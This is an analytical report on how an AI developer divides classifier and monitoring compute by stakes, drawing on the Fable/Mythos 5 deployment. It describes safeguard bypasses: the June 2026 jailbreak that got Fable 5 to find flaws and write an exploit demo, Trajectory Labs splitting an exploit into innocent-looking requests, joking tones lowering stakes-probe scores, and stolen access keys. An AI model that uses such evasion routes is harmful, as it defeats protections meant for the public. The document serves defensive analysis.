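Fable 5's classifiers aim to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. Anthropic judges that these uses help attackers far more than defenders. Evading antivirus software is also prohibited, even though defenders do it too, because the potential harm is high and real attacks often involve it. Another category, high-risk dual use, covers much of the daily work of security professionals, including penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Only context separates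 this work from a crime, so Anthropic planned to block it until it had better ways to limit access to known good users.

Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin, which means it blocks some requests that are probably harmless to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and taking malware apart to see how it works.

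These categories combine two considerations that a developer should estimate separately. The first is the stakes, which depend on what an attacker gains. The second is the balance between attackers and defenders, which determines how much useful work a block would prevent. High stakes alone don't determine how much compute a subject needs. If a subject is dangerous and has hardly any legitimate users, a developer can block it with a crude classifier that uses little compute. Exploit writing is also dangerous, but many professionals need it, so a more accurate check is worth the extra compute.

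Some boundaries between risk levels also change. Anthropic sorts searches for software flaws by whether other widely available models could find the same flaws, so a rival's release can suddenly move a request from high-risk to low-risk. The developer may then have to retrain its classifier.

### Single requests

For a single request, the developer may have only a few lines of text and some account history. The text can suggest how much damage could follow, even when it doesn't show who is asking or why.

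In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tried to detect potential damage with probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They call an interaction high-stakes if a wrong output from the model could cause real harm. This definition is broader than misuse because it includes interactions with no attacker, such as a nurse asking for a child's dose of a medicine. The probes estimate something like H in the formula, but not the number of attackers or the uplift.

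The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples covering fields such as healthcare, finance and education, with different users, tones and consequences. To keep the probes from simply learning alarming words such as "emergency", they trained a classifier that looked only at which words appeared, and removed the examples it classified most easily. They tested the probes on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical transcripts, conversations about mental health and tasks in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. Human checkers agreed with its labels 86.7% of the time, but with each other only 77.6%.

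The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, roughly matching language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random high-stakes interaction higher than a random low-stakes one. The probes needed about a million times less arithmetic than the language models, assuming that the guarded model has already computed the activations. The hardware saving would be smaller, because an operation count can badly understate the load from a probe, as Reflection AI's server tests showed.

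The probes did less well when false positives had to be kept low. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes interactions, they caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with about 55% for Llama-70B itself when prompted to classify them. In 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are high-stakes, the probe would catch 430, miss 570 and wrongly flag 990 low-stakes ones. With 32 examples from the actual deployment, the average AUROC rose to 0.94, and with 256 it passed 0.97, better than every other monitor in the comparison. A developer should therefore label some of its own traffic before relying on such a probe.

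Removing obvious examples didn't stop the probes from reacting to alarming words. They rated a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. Joking about a serious topic lowered the score, and placing serious content inside an otherwise harmless text could lower it too. The probes also consistently rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did. If the score determines how much protection a request gets, an attacker could write in a joking tone to receive weaker checks.

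McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, which reviewed the cases that the probe scored closest to the median. Averaging the two scores worked better than either monitor alone, even when the language model had only 1 billion parameters and did worse than the probe. The extra compute goes to requests whose stakes are unclear. A developer that wants to catch misuse would also need to send the clearly high-stakes requests to a second check, since the probe doesn't detect bad intent.

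### The Fable 5 bypass of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic came to very different conclusions about the stakes of one jailbreak. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. According to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic said the order cited national security without giving details. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

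Accounts of what led to the order differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says that officials received reports of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, and that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions only the Amazon report and says the order came after the government learned of it.

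Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had given anyone new abilities. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into its safety margin and exposed routine defensive work.

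The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

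### Scoring the bypass

Anthropic used the dispute to propose a common way of judging jailbreaks, with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its follow-up draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to place it on a scale from CJS-0 (Informational) to CJS-4 (Critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Applied to the June bypass, using mainly Anthropic's account of the facts, the criteria give roughly this result:

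| Criterion | What it measures | Evidence on the June bypass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Low, though above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | One exploit demonstration; Anthropic doesn't describe the effort involved | Uncertain |
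| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Expert researchers found it, and officials knew within three days of release | Low to middling |

If capability gain, the first criterion, scores zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated Informational, however easy it is to find or use. With even one point, the other criteria would count too. Discoverability would deserve a higher score if several companies had found the technique independently.

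Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

The zero for June depends on how Anthropic ran its comparison. Confirming a flaw in a file known to contain one is much easier than finding it in a large codebase, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much guidance the weaker models received. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the Amazon report. An attacker who used the technique on other software might have found something the weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders would need the prompts and test results to check this.

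Officials could also have accepted the zero and still worried. Fable 5's safeguards keep the abilities of Mythos 5 from the public, and a bypass within days of release is evidence that a worse one may follow. Anthropic's criteria measure what a particular jailbreak gives attackers, but not how much it should lower confidence in the safeguard, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use more compute. This argument is weaker here because Anthropic had made its safety margin unusually wide so that minor jailbreaks would reach only low-risk material. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

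The criteria also take little account of the victims. Without an adjustment, a jailbreak that threatened a hospital network could get the same score as one that threatened a game server. The draft lets reviewers raise a score, but never lower it, for reasons such as a severe new flaw in widely used software or the lack of any quick fix.

### How far off the estimates can be, and who makes them

Estimating stakes means multiplying several uncertain numbers. If each of the three numbers in the earlier formula could independently be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of about seven, and the $2 million estimate becomes a range from about $300,000 to $13 million. That error could move a jailbreak up or down a level on Anthropic's scale. Estimates of uplift are especially sensitive to error because uplift is the difference between attackers' success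 rates with and without the model. If attackers succeed 15% of the time with the model, uplift is ten percentage points when their success rate without it is 5%, but only five points when that rate is 10%.

Test ranges without defenders make attacks look easier than they are, while a limit on computation can hide what a model could do with more. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, the model was still improving as it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Tests also become too easy. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" with less conviction than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic also revised its estimate for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered a gap in its classifiers that had gone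 unnoticed for eleven months. The earlier estimate had made the deployment look safer than it was.

Developers make most of these judgements about their own products. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic decided which weaker models to compare with Fable 5. Developers have a reason to prefer a lower rating, because it lets them use less safeguard compute and refuse fewer customers. The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 don't remove this conflict, because both let developers choose their own thresholds. The Code asks developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and the bill requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds.

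AISI and Irregular run their own tests, which partly check a developer's estimate of capability. Outsiders have more trouble checking the number of attackers, because the developer holds the account records. A government can also impose its own judgement, as the Commerce Department did in June, and a developer without an agreed way to measure stakes then has little basis for contesting it. At a minimum, a developer should record who made each estimate, which weaker tools they compared and when, and repeat the comparison when a stronger open-weight model comes out.

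## Dividing a safeguard budget between high and low stakes

Once a developer has rated its models, subjects and requests by stakes, it has to decide how much more compute to give those with higher ratings. Ozzie Gooen's June 2026 forum post, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggested that they could get a hundred times as much at a modest overall cost. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of making an AI system safer. Gooen argued that sceptics' usual objection to expensive safeguards, that a company paying for them will lose customers to a cheaper rival, assumes the company pays on every action. If one action in a thousand costs 100 times as much as usual and the others cost the same, the total rises from 1,000 units to 1,099, or about 10%.

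Gooen was thinking mainly of agents doing critical work, such as deploying a frontier model or migrating an important database. Some of the extra money might pay for a more thoroughly vetted model, which doesn't count as safeguard compute. The same arithmetic applies to classifiers and second-model review. But concentrating the budget on high-stakes actions only helps if dangerous actions are few, the developer can recognise them, extra compute makes them safer, and attackers can't switch to less protected actions.

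### How rare and recognisable dangerous actions are

The best count of risky actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command) made through the company's public programming interface. Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, but that is eight times the share in Gooen's example. Spending 100 times as much on each of these actions as on the others would add about 79% to the total. To keep the increase to 10%, the developer could spend only 13 or 14 times as much on each.

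Irreversibility is also a rough proxy for danger. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. An agent can show medical records to the wrong person without altering any data, and retrieving and displaying patients' records was among the riskiest groups of actions, with an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10.

A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic had to rate each action in isolation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude to research and register web domains, configure servers, send phishing emails and organise stolen data. An ordinary web administrator does several of these things every week. In cases like this, the danger comes from the whole sequence, so a developer may need to run compute-heavy checks on everything a suspicious account does.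 After studying banned accounts, Anthropic extended its probes to cover the high-risk patterns of behaviour it found.

Gooen proposed two ways to find the critical tasks. A developer can get better at judging which tasks matter, or it can arrange the work so that critical actions pass through a few known points, much as a company lets only a few employees use its bank account. The second method is more reliable where it is possible. If agents can change a production database only through one service, the developer can put the compute-intensive check there and doesn't have to guess from a request's wording whether it is critical. This method doesn't work for dangerous information, which a model can reveal in any conversation.

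A reader commenting on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* objected that "top n% of tasks" was ambiguous, since developers already run classifiers on every prompt and guard their strongest models more closely. The objection is fair, because a developer that ranks requests by the model's capability will choose a different top n% from one that ranks them by the damage an error could do.

A safeguard can also look for clearly safe requests instead of dangerous ones. *SafeHarbor* (2026), a guardrail for agents, lets a request skip the compute-intensive check only if it has a low harm score and closely resembles known benign requests. It sends anything ambiguous to a language model for judgement. Unfamiliar attacks therefore get more scrutiny by default, but unusual, innocent work also uses extra compute.

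### The allocation rule

Suppose a developer has sorted its traffic into classes. Class *i* has *nᵢ* requests, a share *rᵢ* of them are misuse, and each successful misuse does harm *Hᵢ*. If the developer uses *c* units of safeguard compute on a request, the safeguard misses a share *m*(*c*) of misuse. The developer wants to minimise the total expected harm,

Σ *nᵢ* × *rᵢ* × *Hᵢ* × *m*(*cᵢ*),

without using more than a fixed total of compute, Σ *nᵢcᵢ* = *C*. Let *aᵢ* = *rᵢHᵢ*, which is the expected harm per request with no safeguard. At the best division, every class that gets any compute satisfies

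−*aᵢ* × *m*′(*cᵢ*) = λ,

where *m*′ is the slope of the miss rate and λ is the same number for all classes. In other words, the last unit of compute per request prevents equal harm everywhere. If one more unit would prevent $3 of harm on a biology request and $1 on a cooking request, the developer should move compute from cooking to biology until the two are equal. The number of requests in a class drops out, because a class twice as large has twice as much harm to prevent but also costs twice as much to protect.

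The US Navy developed the same mathematics during the Second World War to search for submarines. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) gives the modern version, in which searchers always put their next bit of effort where it brings the highest return. The rule requires diminishing returns, meaning that each additional hour in one patch of sea adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before.

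How much the high-stakes class should get depends on the shape of *m*(*c*). A common assumption in search theory is that each unit of effort catches the same fraction of what remains, so that *m*(*c*) = exp(−*kc*), where *k* measures how effective the compute is. The rule then gives *c* = ln(*ka*/λ)/*k*. Compute rises with the logarithm of expected harm, so a tenfold increase in harm adds about 2.3/*k* units per request. A class with *ka* below λ gets nothing.

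If *m*(*c*) = 1/*c*, the rule gives *c* = √(*a*/λ), so a request with 100 times the expected harm should get ten times the compute. As a miss rate, 1/*c* makes sense only above one unit, because below that it exceeds 100%. But the formula also fits a criminal who keeps using an account until a reviewer audits it. If audits occur at random, at an average rate of *c* a month, the expected wait is 1/*c* months, and the harm grows in proportion to the wait. So the square root suits audits meant to end a continuing operation, and the logarithm suits checks that have to stop a single dangerous answer.

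### A worked example

In this invented example, 1% of requests are high-stakes and have 1,000 times the expected harm of ordinary ones. The average budget is one unit per request, and *k* = 1. Without safeguards, an ordinary request has an expected harm of 1, so the average over all traffic is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99.

If every request gets one unit, the safeguard misses e⁻¹, or 37%, of misuse, and the loss is 4.04. The best division gives each high-stakes request ln(1,000) = 6.91 units more than an ordinary one. With the average kept at one unit, ordinary requests get 0.93 units and high-stakes requests get 7.84, which reduces the loss to 0.39. To match that loss while protecting every request equally, a developer would need 3.3 units per request, more than three times the budget.

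The table also shows the losses when high-stakes misuse ends up in the ordinary tier, either through sorting errors or because attackers have moved there. The last column repeats the calculation for audits, where the best division is 0.77 units for ordinary traffic and 24.2 for high-stakes traffic. Losses can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Plan | Loss when a check must stop each request, *m* = e⁻ᶜ | Loss when harm lasts until an audit, 1/*c* |
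|---|---|---|
| Equal compute for every request | 4.04 | 10.99 |
| Best division, perfect sorting | 0.39 | 1.71 |
| A tenth of high-stakes misuse in the ordinary tier | 0.79 | 2.97 |
| Half of it there | 2.36 | 8.03 |
| All of it there | 4.33 | 14.36 |
| Share at which tiering does no better than equal compute | 93% | 73% |

Tiering tolerates a lot of error here because the high-stakes tier is small. Giving it nearly eight units per request takes only 0.07 units from each ordinary request, and about 92% of the compute still goes to ordinary traffic. Even if all the dangerous misuse moves to the ordinary tier, the result is only 7% worse than with equal compute. If high-stakes requests made up 10% of traffic instead of 1%, ordinary requests would get just 0.31 units, and tiering would do worse than equal compute once about half the dangerous misuse had moved. A developer that labels much of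 its traffic "high-stakes" therefore takes a bigger risk with the rest.

Sorting requests into the wrong tier increases the loss far more than misestimating the stakes does. Suppose high-stakes requests have 7,000 times the expected harm of ordinary ones, not the 1,000 times the developer assumed. That factor of seven is about as far off as the earlier estimate of harm could be. The division above then gives a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the best division at the true ratio. But each percentage point of high-stakes misuse sorted into the ordinary tier adds about 0.04 to the loss, a tenth of the original total.

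When a tenth of high-stakes misuse is sorted into the ordinary tier, the best new division of the budget reduces the loss only from 0.788 to 0.786. The developer would need 69% more compute to bring the loss back to 0.39, so improving the sorting may be more useful than extending the deepest checks.

Even a mediocre sorter can be worth having if attackers don't try to fool it. The stakes probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught about 43% of high-stakes interactions while flagging 1% of the others. In this example, a sorter with that accuracy would leave a loss of about 2.6, which is far from the optimum but well below 4.04. It would use 3% more compute than planned because it would wrongly send some ordinary requests for deep checks.

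*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual framework for allocating compute and oversight, warns that a router with good average accuracy can still send the most severe cases down the low-compute path. If the 10% of misuse that is missorted includes the most harmful tenth of attacks, the loss will be well above 0.79.

### Whether more compute buys more protection

The exponential curve overstates the benefit of checks that use a lot of compute. At 7.84 units, it implies that the safeguard misses only one harmful request in about 2,500. That would require each additional check to make its mistakes independently of the others, but a jailbreak that fools one classifier may well fool another trained on similar data. If 5% of misuse gets past every available check, the loss under the best division rises from 0.39 to 0.92, and 0.55 of that loss remains no matter how much compute the developer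 uses.

Some small monitors do as well as much larger ones, as the stakes probes did. Adding a weaker language model to those probes probably helped because the two monitors made different mistakes, so using the same compute to enlarge one of them might have helped less.

*SafeDepth* (2026) found a related risk in models that save compute by skipping some of their layers for some tokens. Skipping layers could seriously weaken the effect of safety training without hurting performance on normal tasks, but running more layers didn't always make the answers safer. The paper studies the guarded model's own computation and doesn't test separate monitors, so it offers only an analogy for them.

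The allocation rule still holds as long as *c* stands for compute used in the best available way. If a probe beats a model that uses a thousand times more compute, the developer should use the probe. The resulting curve can't slope upwards, because the developer can always leave compute unused, but it can become flat. At that point, the developer should stop adding compute and needs another measure for the remaining high-stakes risk, such as checking users' identities or refusing to discuss the subject.

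The benefit of adding compute may also rise in steps. A reviewer model might be useless until it has enough compute to read a whole session, and then catch a lot. In that case, comparing the benefit of the next small unit of compute is misleading, and the developer should compare complete packages of checks.

A weaker check sometimes warrants more compute. If *k* for high-stakes requests were 0.5 instead of 1, so that each unit caught less, the best allocation for them would rise from 7.84 units to 14.2, because the harm is so large that the developer should compensate with more checking. High-stakes requests should get no compute only when *k* is so low that even the first unit would prevent less harm there than elsewhere.

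### What happens when attackers move

So far we have assumed a fixed misuse rate in each class, but real attackers move to whichever tier is least protected, which is called displacement. An attacker may disguise the same dangerous request as an ordinary one, which keeps the full harm of the original plan, or switch to a less closely guarded kind of misuse, which does less harm.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it. The report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, which involved illicit distillation, targeted Fable or the Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable and most heavily guarded models. The others involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Attackers may have avoided Fable and the Mythos class because of the safeguards. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about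 two of those nine months, and Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new. It may also have missed misuse of Fable.

There is clearer evidence that attackers use several companies' models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the people behind a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to work on phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI also found that an actor it had previously disrupted was the one Anthropic had just described in a report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. People who already have accounts with several services can easily move between them, though none of these cases shows that a stricter safeguard caused anyone to switch.

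In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed part of the falling cost of attacks to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If a developer's safeguards drive an attacker to an open model, they still prevent the uplift that the guarded model would have given. But an attacker who buys access from a reseller, or steals it, can keep using the guarded model under another customer's name. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an AI access key from a company they had broken into and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A tier that applies looser checks to customers with good reputations would apply them to such attackers too.

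#### Evidence from terrorism and crime

Research on terrorism offers a longer record. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) reviews studies finding that terrorists turned from hijacking to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors, and attacked more businesses and private individuals as governments better protected official and military targets.

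The results for ordinary crime are more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed more than 100 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks or lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they found displacement in 26% of the instances they examined and the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also fell beyond the protected area, in 27%. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

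The 26% is a share of instances, so it doesn't mean that 26% of criminals moved, and a developer can't compare it directly with the 93% break-even point. Moving is also easier online. A burglar who finds a street well protected has to learn about another one, but someone using a model through an API may only need to change the model's name in a line of code. Disguising a request takes more skill, but an attacker can try many versions with little effort until the developer closes the account. Developers should therefore expect more displacement than the crime studies found, and test for it in their own traffic.

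#### Dividing compute against a strategic attacker

When attackers can choose freely, past misuse rates are a poor guide to what they will target next. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analyses how to divide a fixed defence budget against opponents who attack wherever they expect the best result. The usual solution is to minimise the worst case by repeatedly strengthening the most attractive target until the defended targets are equally attractive.

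For safeguard compute, this means making *Hᵢ* × *m*(*cᵢ*) equal across the classes, with the misuse rate left out. Suppose the factor of 1,000 in the worked example consists of ten times as much misuse and 100 times as much harm per success. Attackers who can pick any class and want to do as much harm as possible respond only to the difference in harm per success. The developer should then still give high-stakes requests more compute than ordinary ones, but the gap shrinks to ln(100) = 4.6 units, with 5.56 units for high-stakes requests and 0.95 for ordinary ones.

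A developer needs to know what attackers want as well as how severe an attack would be, because few attackers simply want to do the most harm. Mathews and Lowenberg show that if a state knows which of two targets terrorists value more, it should protect that one more heavily, even if the state values the other more. Several of the groups in Anthropic's report wanted money and stole customer data and payment cards. A developer that sets safeguards only by how bad an outcome would be for society could leave fraud lightly guarded and attract the most numerous criminals.

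The models also differ on whether secrecy helps. In some, a government does better if terrorists can see its defences, because it can steer them towards less valuable targets. In others, where neither side knows the other's strength, hiding the defences can be better. If an AI developer announces that it checks biology questions more strictly, it may steer would-be poisoners away from the subject, but it also encourages them to disguise their questions as being about something else.

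### The case for protecting ordinary traffic well

If all attackers could perfectly disguise dangerous requests as ordinary ones, the ordinary tier would determine how safe the system was. Any extra compute in the high-stakes tier would be wasted, so equal protection would be best. When sorting is imperfect but still catches some dangerous requests, a developer can give all traffic a strong minimum level of protection and add extra checks for high stakes. Similarly, in Powell's analysis, a government can also pay for border defence or intelligence that protects every site at once.

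Minimising expected harm already leaves fairly strong minimum safeguards in the worked example, but Abbas and colleagues give a reason to go further. They divide failures into those that can defensibly be given a price, such as a mistaken refund, and severe ones, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data. They set a maximum acceptable probability for the severe failures, and no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding it.

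Suppose the developer in the example decides to let through no more than 1% of high-stakes misuse across both tiers. If a tenth of that misuse appears in the ordinary tier, about 4% gets through under the original division. Meeting the limit with the least compute takes 2.3 units for each ordinary request and 9.1 for each high-stakes one, an average of 2.4. The floor for ordinary requests more than doubles because almost all the remaining misses happen in that tier. Protecting every request equally would take 4.6 units per request. A hard limit on severe harm therefore supports a much higher floor, but it doesn't require equal compute unless almost all attackers can move to the ordinary tier.

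#### Random deep checks

A developer could also send a random sample of ordinary requests to the deep check, but this is an inefficient way to stop individual requests. In the example, deep checks on a random 1% of ordinary traffic would use an average of 0.07 units per request and stop 1% of the misuse that the floor misses. Spreading the same compute evenly over ordinary traffic would stop nearly 7% of that misuse.

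Random checks work better against long operations. If someone sends 500 requests, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, and finding one can lead the developer to the whole account. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how much dangerous misuse is reaching the ordinary tier, which it must know to judge whether its tiers work. The sample has to be large because misuse is rare. If one ordinary request in 100,000 is dangerous, a million deep checks will include only about ten dangerous requests.

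William Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), worked out how to weight such a sample. Press considered airport screening and police checks, where officers look for one offender among *N* people and have an estimate *pⱼ* of the probability that person *j* is the offender. If each check picks person *j* with probability *qⱼ*, the average number of checks needed to find the offender is Σ *pⱼ*/*qⱼ*. Picking people uniformly at random takes *N* checks on average. Picking them in proportion to suspicion, which Press calls strong profiling, also takes *N*, because the officers keep checking the same suspicious but innocent people. The average is lowest when *qⱼ* is proportional to the square root of *pⱼ*.

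Suppose a developer knows that one of its 10,000 accounts belongs to a criminal, and that 100 of them are each 1,000 times as likely to be the criminal's as any of the rest. Auditing accounts at random takes 10,000 checks on average to find the criminal, and so does auditing them in proportion to their likelihood. Square-root sampling audits the suspicious accounts about 32 times as often as the others and takes about 1,550 checks. As in the allocation rule for audits, the square root appears because the developer is minimising an expected wait.

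Press assumes that the officers can't work down a list from most to least suspicious, checking each person once. A developer with good records can do this, and in this example would need only about 500 checks. The result therefore applies less to logged accounts than to airport queues. It applies better when accounts may have been stolen since they passed an audit, because rechecking them is then useful.

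Press also considers checks that don't always recognise the offender. The best sampling rate is then proportional to √(*pⱼ*/*sⱼ*), where *sⱼ* is the chance of recognising the offender in one check, so it rises as recognition gets harder. If reviewers recognise fraud a quarter as often in one language as in another, an account in the first language should be audited twice as often as an equally suspicious account in the second. A developer that puts its audits where it already catches most people would instead audit the second language more.

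#### Uniform rules

There is a case for uniform protection even if attackers don't move, because any tiered plan relies on the developer's beliefs about where the danger lies. Hong points out that the standard search plan maximises the chance of success according to the analyst's beliefs, which may differ from the true chance. Suppose searchers think there is a 90% chance that a target is in the first of two areas, have four units of effort, and detect it with probability 1 − e⁻ʸ after *y* units in the right area. The best plan puts 3.1 units in the first area and 0.9 in the second. The searchers would estimate their chance of success at 92%, compared with 86% for an equal split. But if the target is in the second area, their chance is only 59%. An equal split avoids that result in exchange for a lower expected chance of success, which may be worthwhile for a new model whose dangers nobody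 understands yet.

On fairness, Abbas and colleagues accept that a company may give more valuable requests faster or more convenient service, but insist that limits on severe harm be the same for low-value and high-value requests, and for each group that a failure could affect. Otherwise a company could protect a free chatbot's users much less well than a bank's customers. Meeting the same limits may take far more compute in some cases than in others.

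Giving all traffic equal compute is also easier to run, since it needs no system to sort traffic by stakes and leaves attackers no boundary between tiers to exploit. But the argument for tiers becomes stronger as checks get more expensive, and few companies could afford Gooen's hundredfold cost on all their traffic.

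## Setting tiers by model, subject and user

A developer that protects some requests more than others needs rules that its software and staff can apply. It must choose which models get the extra safeguards, which subjects they cover, what happens to a flagged request, who can have the safeguards lifted, and what records to keep. Anthropic made all five choices publicly in June 2026, when it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic charged the same price for each, so customers could get looser safeguards only by qualifying for them.

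Two later versions kept this arrangement but changed many details. Anthropic announced the first in September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, and the second in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| | Version 5, June | Version 5.1, September | Version 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity on Fable | Requests that the classifiers flag fall back to Opus 4.8 | Anyone can look for flaws in source code; exploits and penetration tests still fall back | Strong safeguards remain |
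| Biology on Fable | Most requests fall back to Opus 4.8 | Research and development falls back to Opus 5 | Strong safeguards remain |
| Who can use Mythos | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with some biologists to follow | A set of US organisations | Vetted organisations, through a cybersecurity or a life sciences programme |
| Records | 30 days for all traffic | 30 days, with a temporary exception for eligible customers | 30 days by default on Mythos, with a temporary exception for some security customers |

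### Which models get the extra safeguards

Anthropic applies its strictest safeguards to the Mythos class, its most capable group of models, which includes Fable. Its formal risk thresholds only partly explain this choice. The company's compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations alone and develop new techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 puts the model in Tier 1, but the company added blocks anyway because the model did so well in tests. In one test, which left out some of Firefox's usual defences, models tried to turn known crashes in the browser into working exploits. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of 250 trials, compared with 52.4% for Claude Opus 5, from the next class down.

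Opus 5 also has cyber classifiers, but they trigger less often than Fable 5.1's. Protection therefore increases from one model class to the next, and Anthropic can tighten it before a model crosses a formal threshold.

Because of this discretion, outsiders can't predict when a model will move up a level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the November model had not reached Anthropic's next biology threshold, but asked what result would have put it there. A developer could answer that and still keep its discretion if, before testing, it published a score that would automatically trigger the stronger safeguards.

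### Which subjects they cover

Fable 5 restricted three subjects at launch, the first of which was cybersecurity. The cybersecurity classifiers covered more than exploits because Mythos-class models can carry out several stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and then moving through it.

In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. It broadened the block because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. As evidence, it cited a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. Anthropic noted that the same skill could help someone design a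 dangerous virus, but also that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The test is good evidence that the model can help biologists, but much weaker evidence that it could help design a pathogen. Anthropic accepted such a broad block because it wanted to release Fable sooner.

Distillation is a pattern of use more than a subject, since someone copying a model may ask it about anything. It can cause harm indirectly, if whoever copies the model releases the result without adequate safeguards. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic from competitors, so outsiders have reason to ask for more evidence of the danger than they would for bioweapons.

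The September rules now let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable still hands over requests to search compiled programs, the machine-readable form that customers usually receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't, so the type of file serves as a rough substitute for an identity check, without excluding anyone for lack of credentials. But much widely used software is open source, and attackers can read it as easily as its maintainers can. The rule is therefore safe only if the next step, writing an exploit, stays blocked. Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, partly because of this change.

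Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, found a partial way round the block on exploits. In about 74 hours of testing, its staff split the job of exploiting a publicly known flaw into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten sessions that used this method produced a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable gave the attackers no uplift. The method would be more worrying if only Fable could write the pieces it supplied. A classifier that judges each request by its subject can't stop this method, because every request belongs to a permitted category.

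### Refusal, fallback or hidden limits

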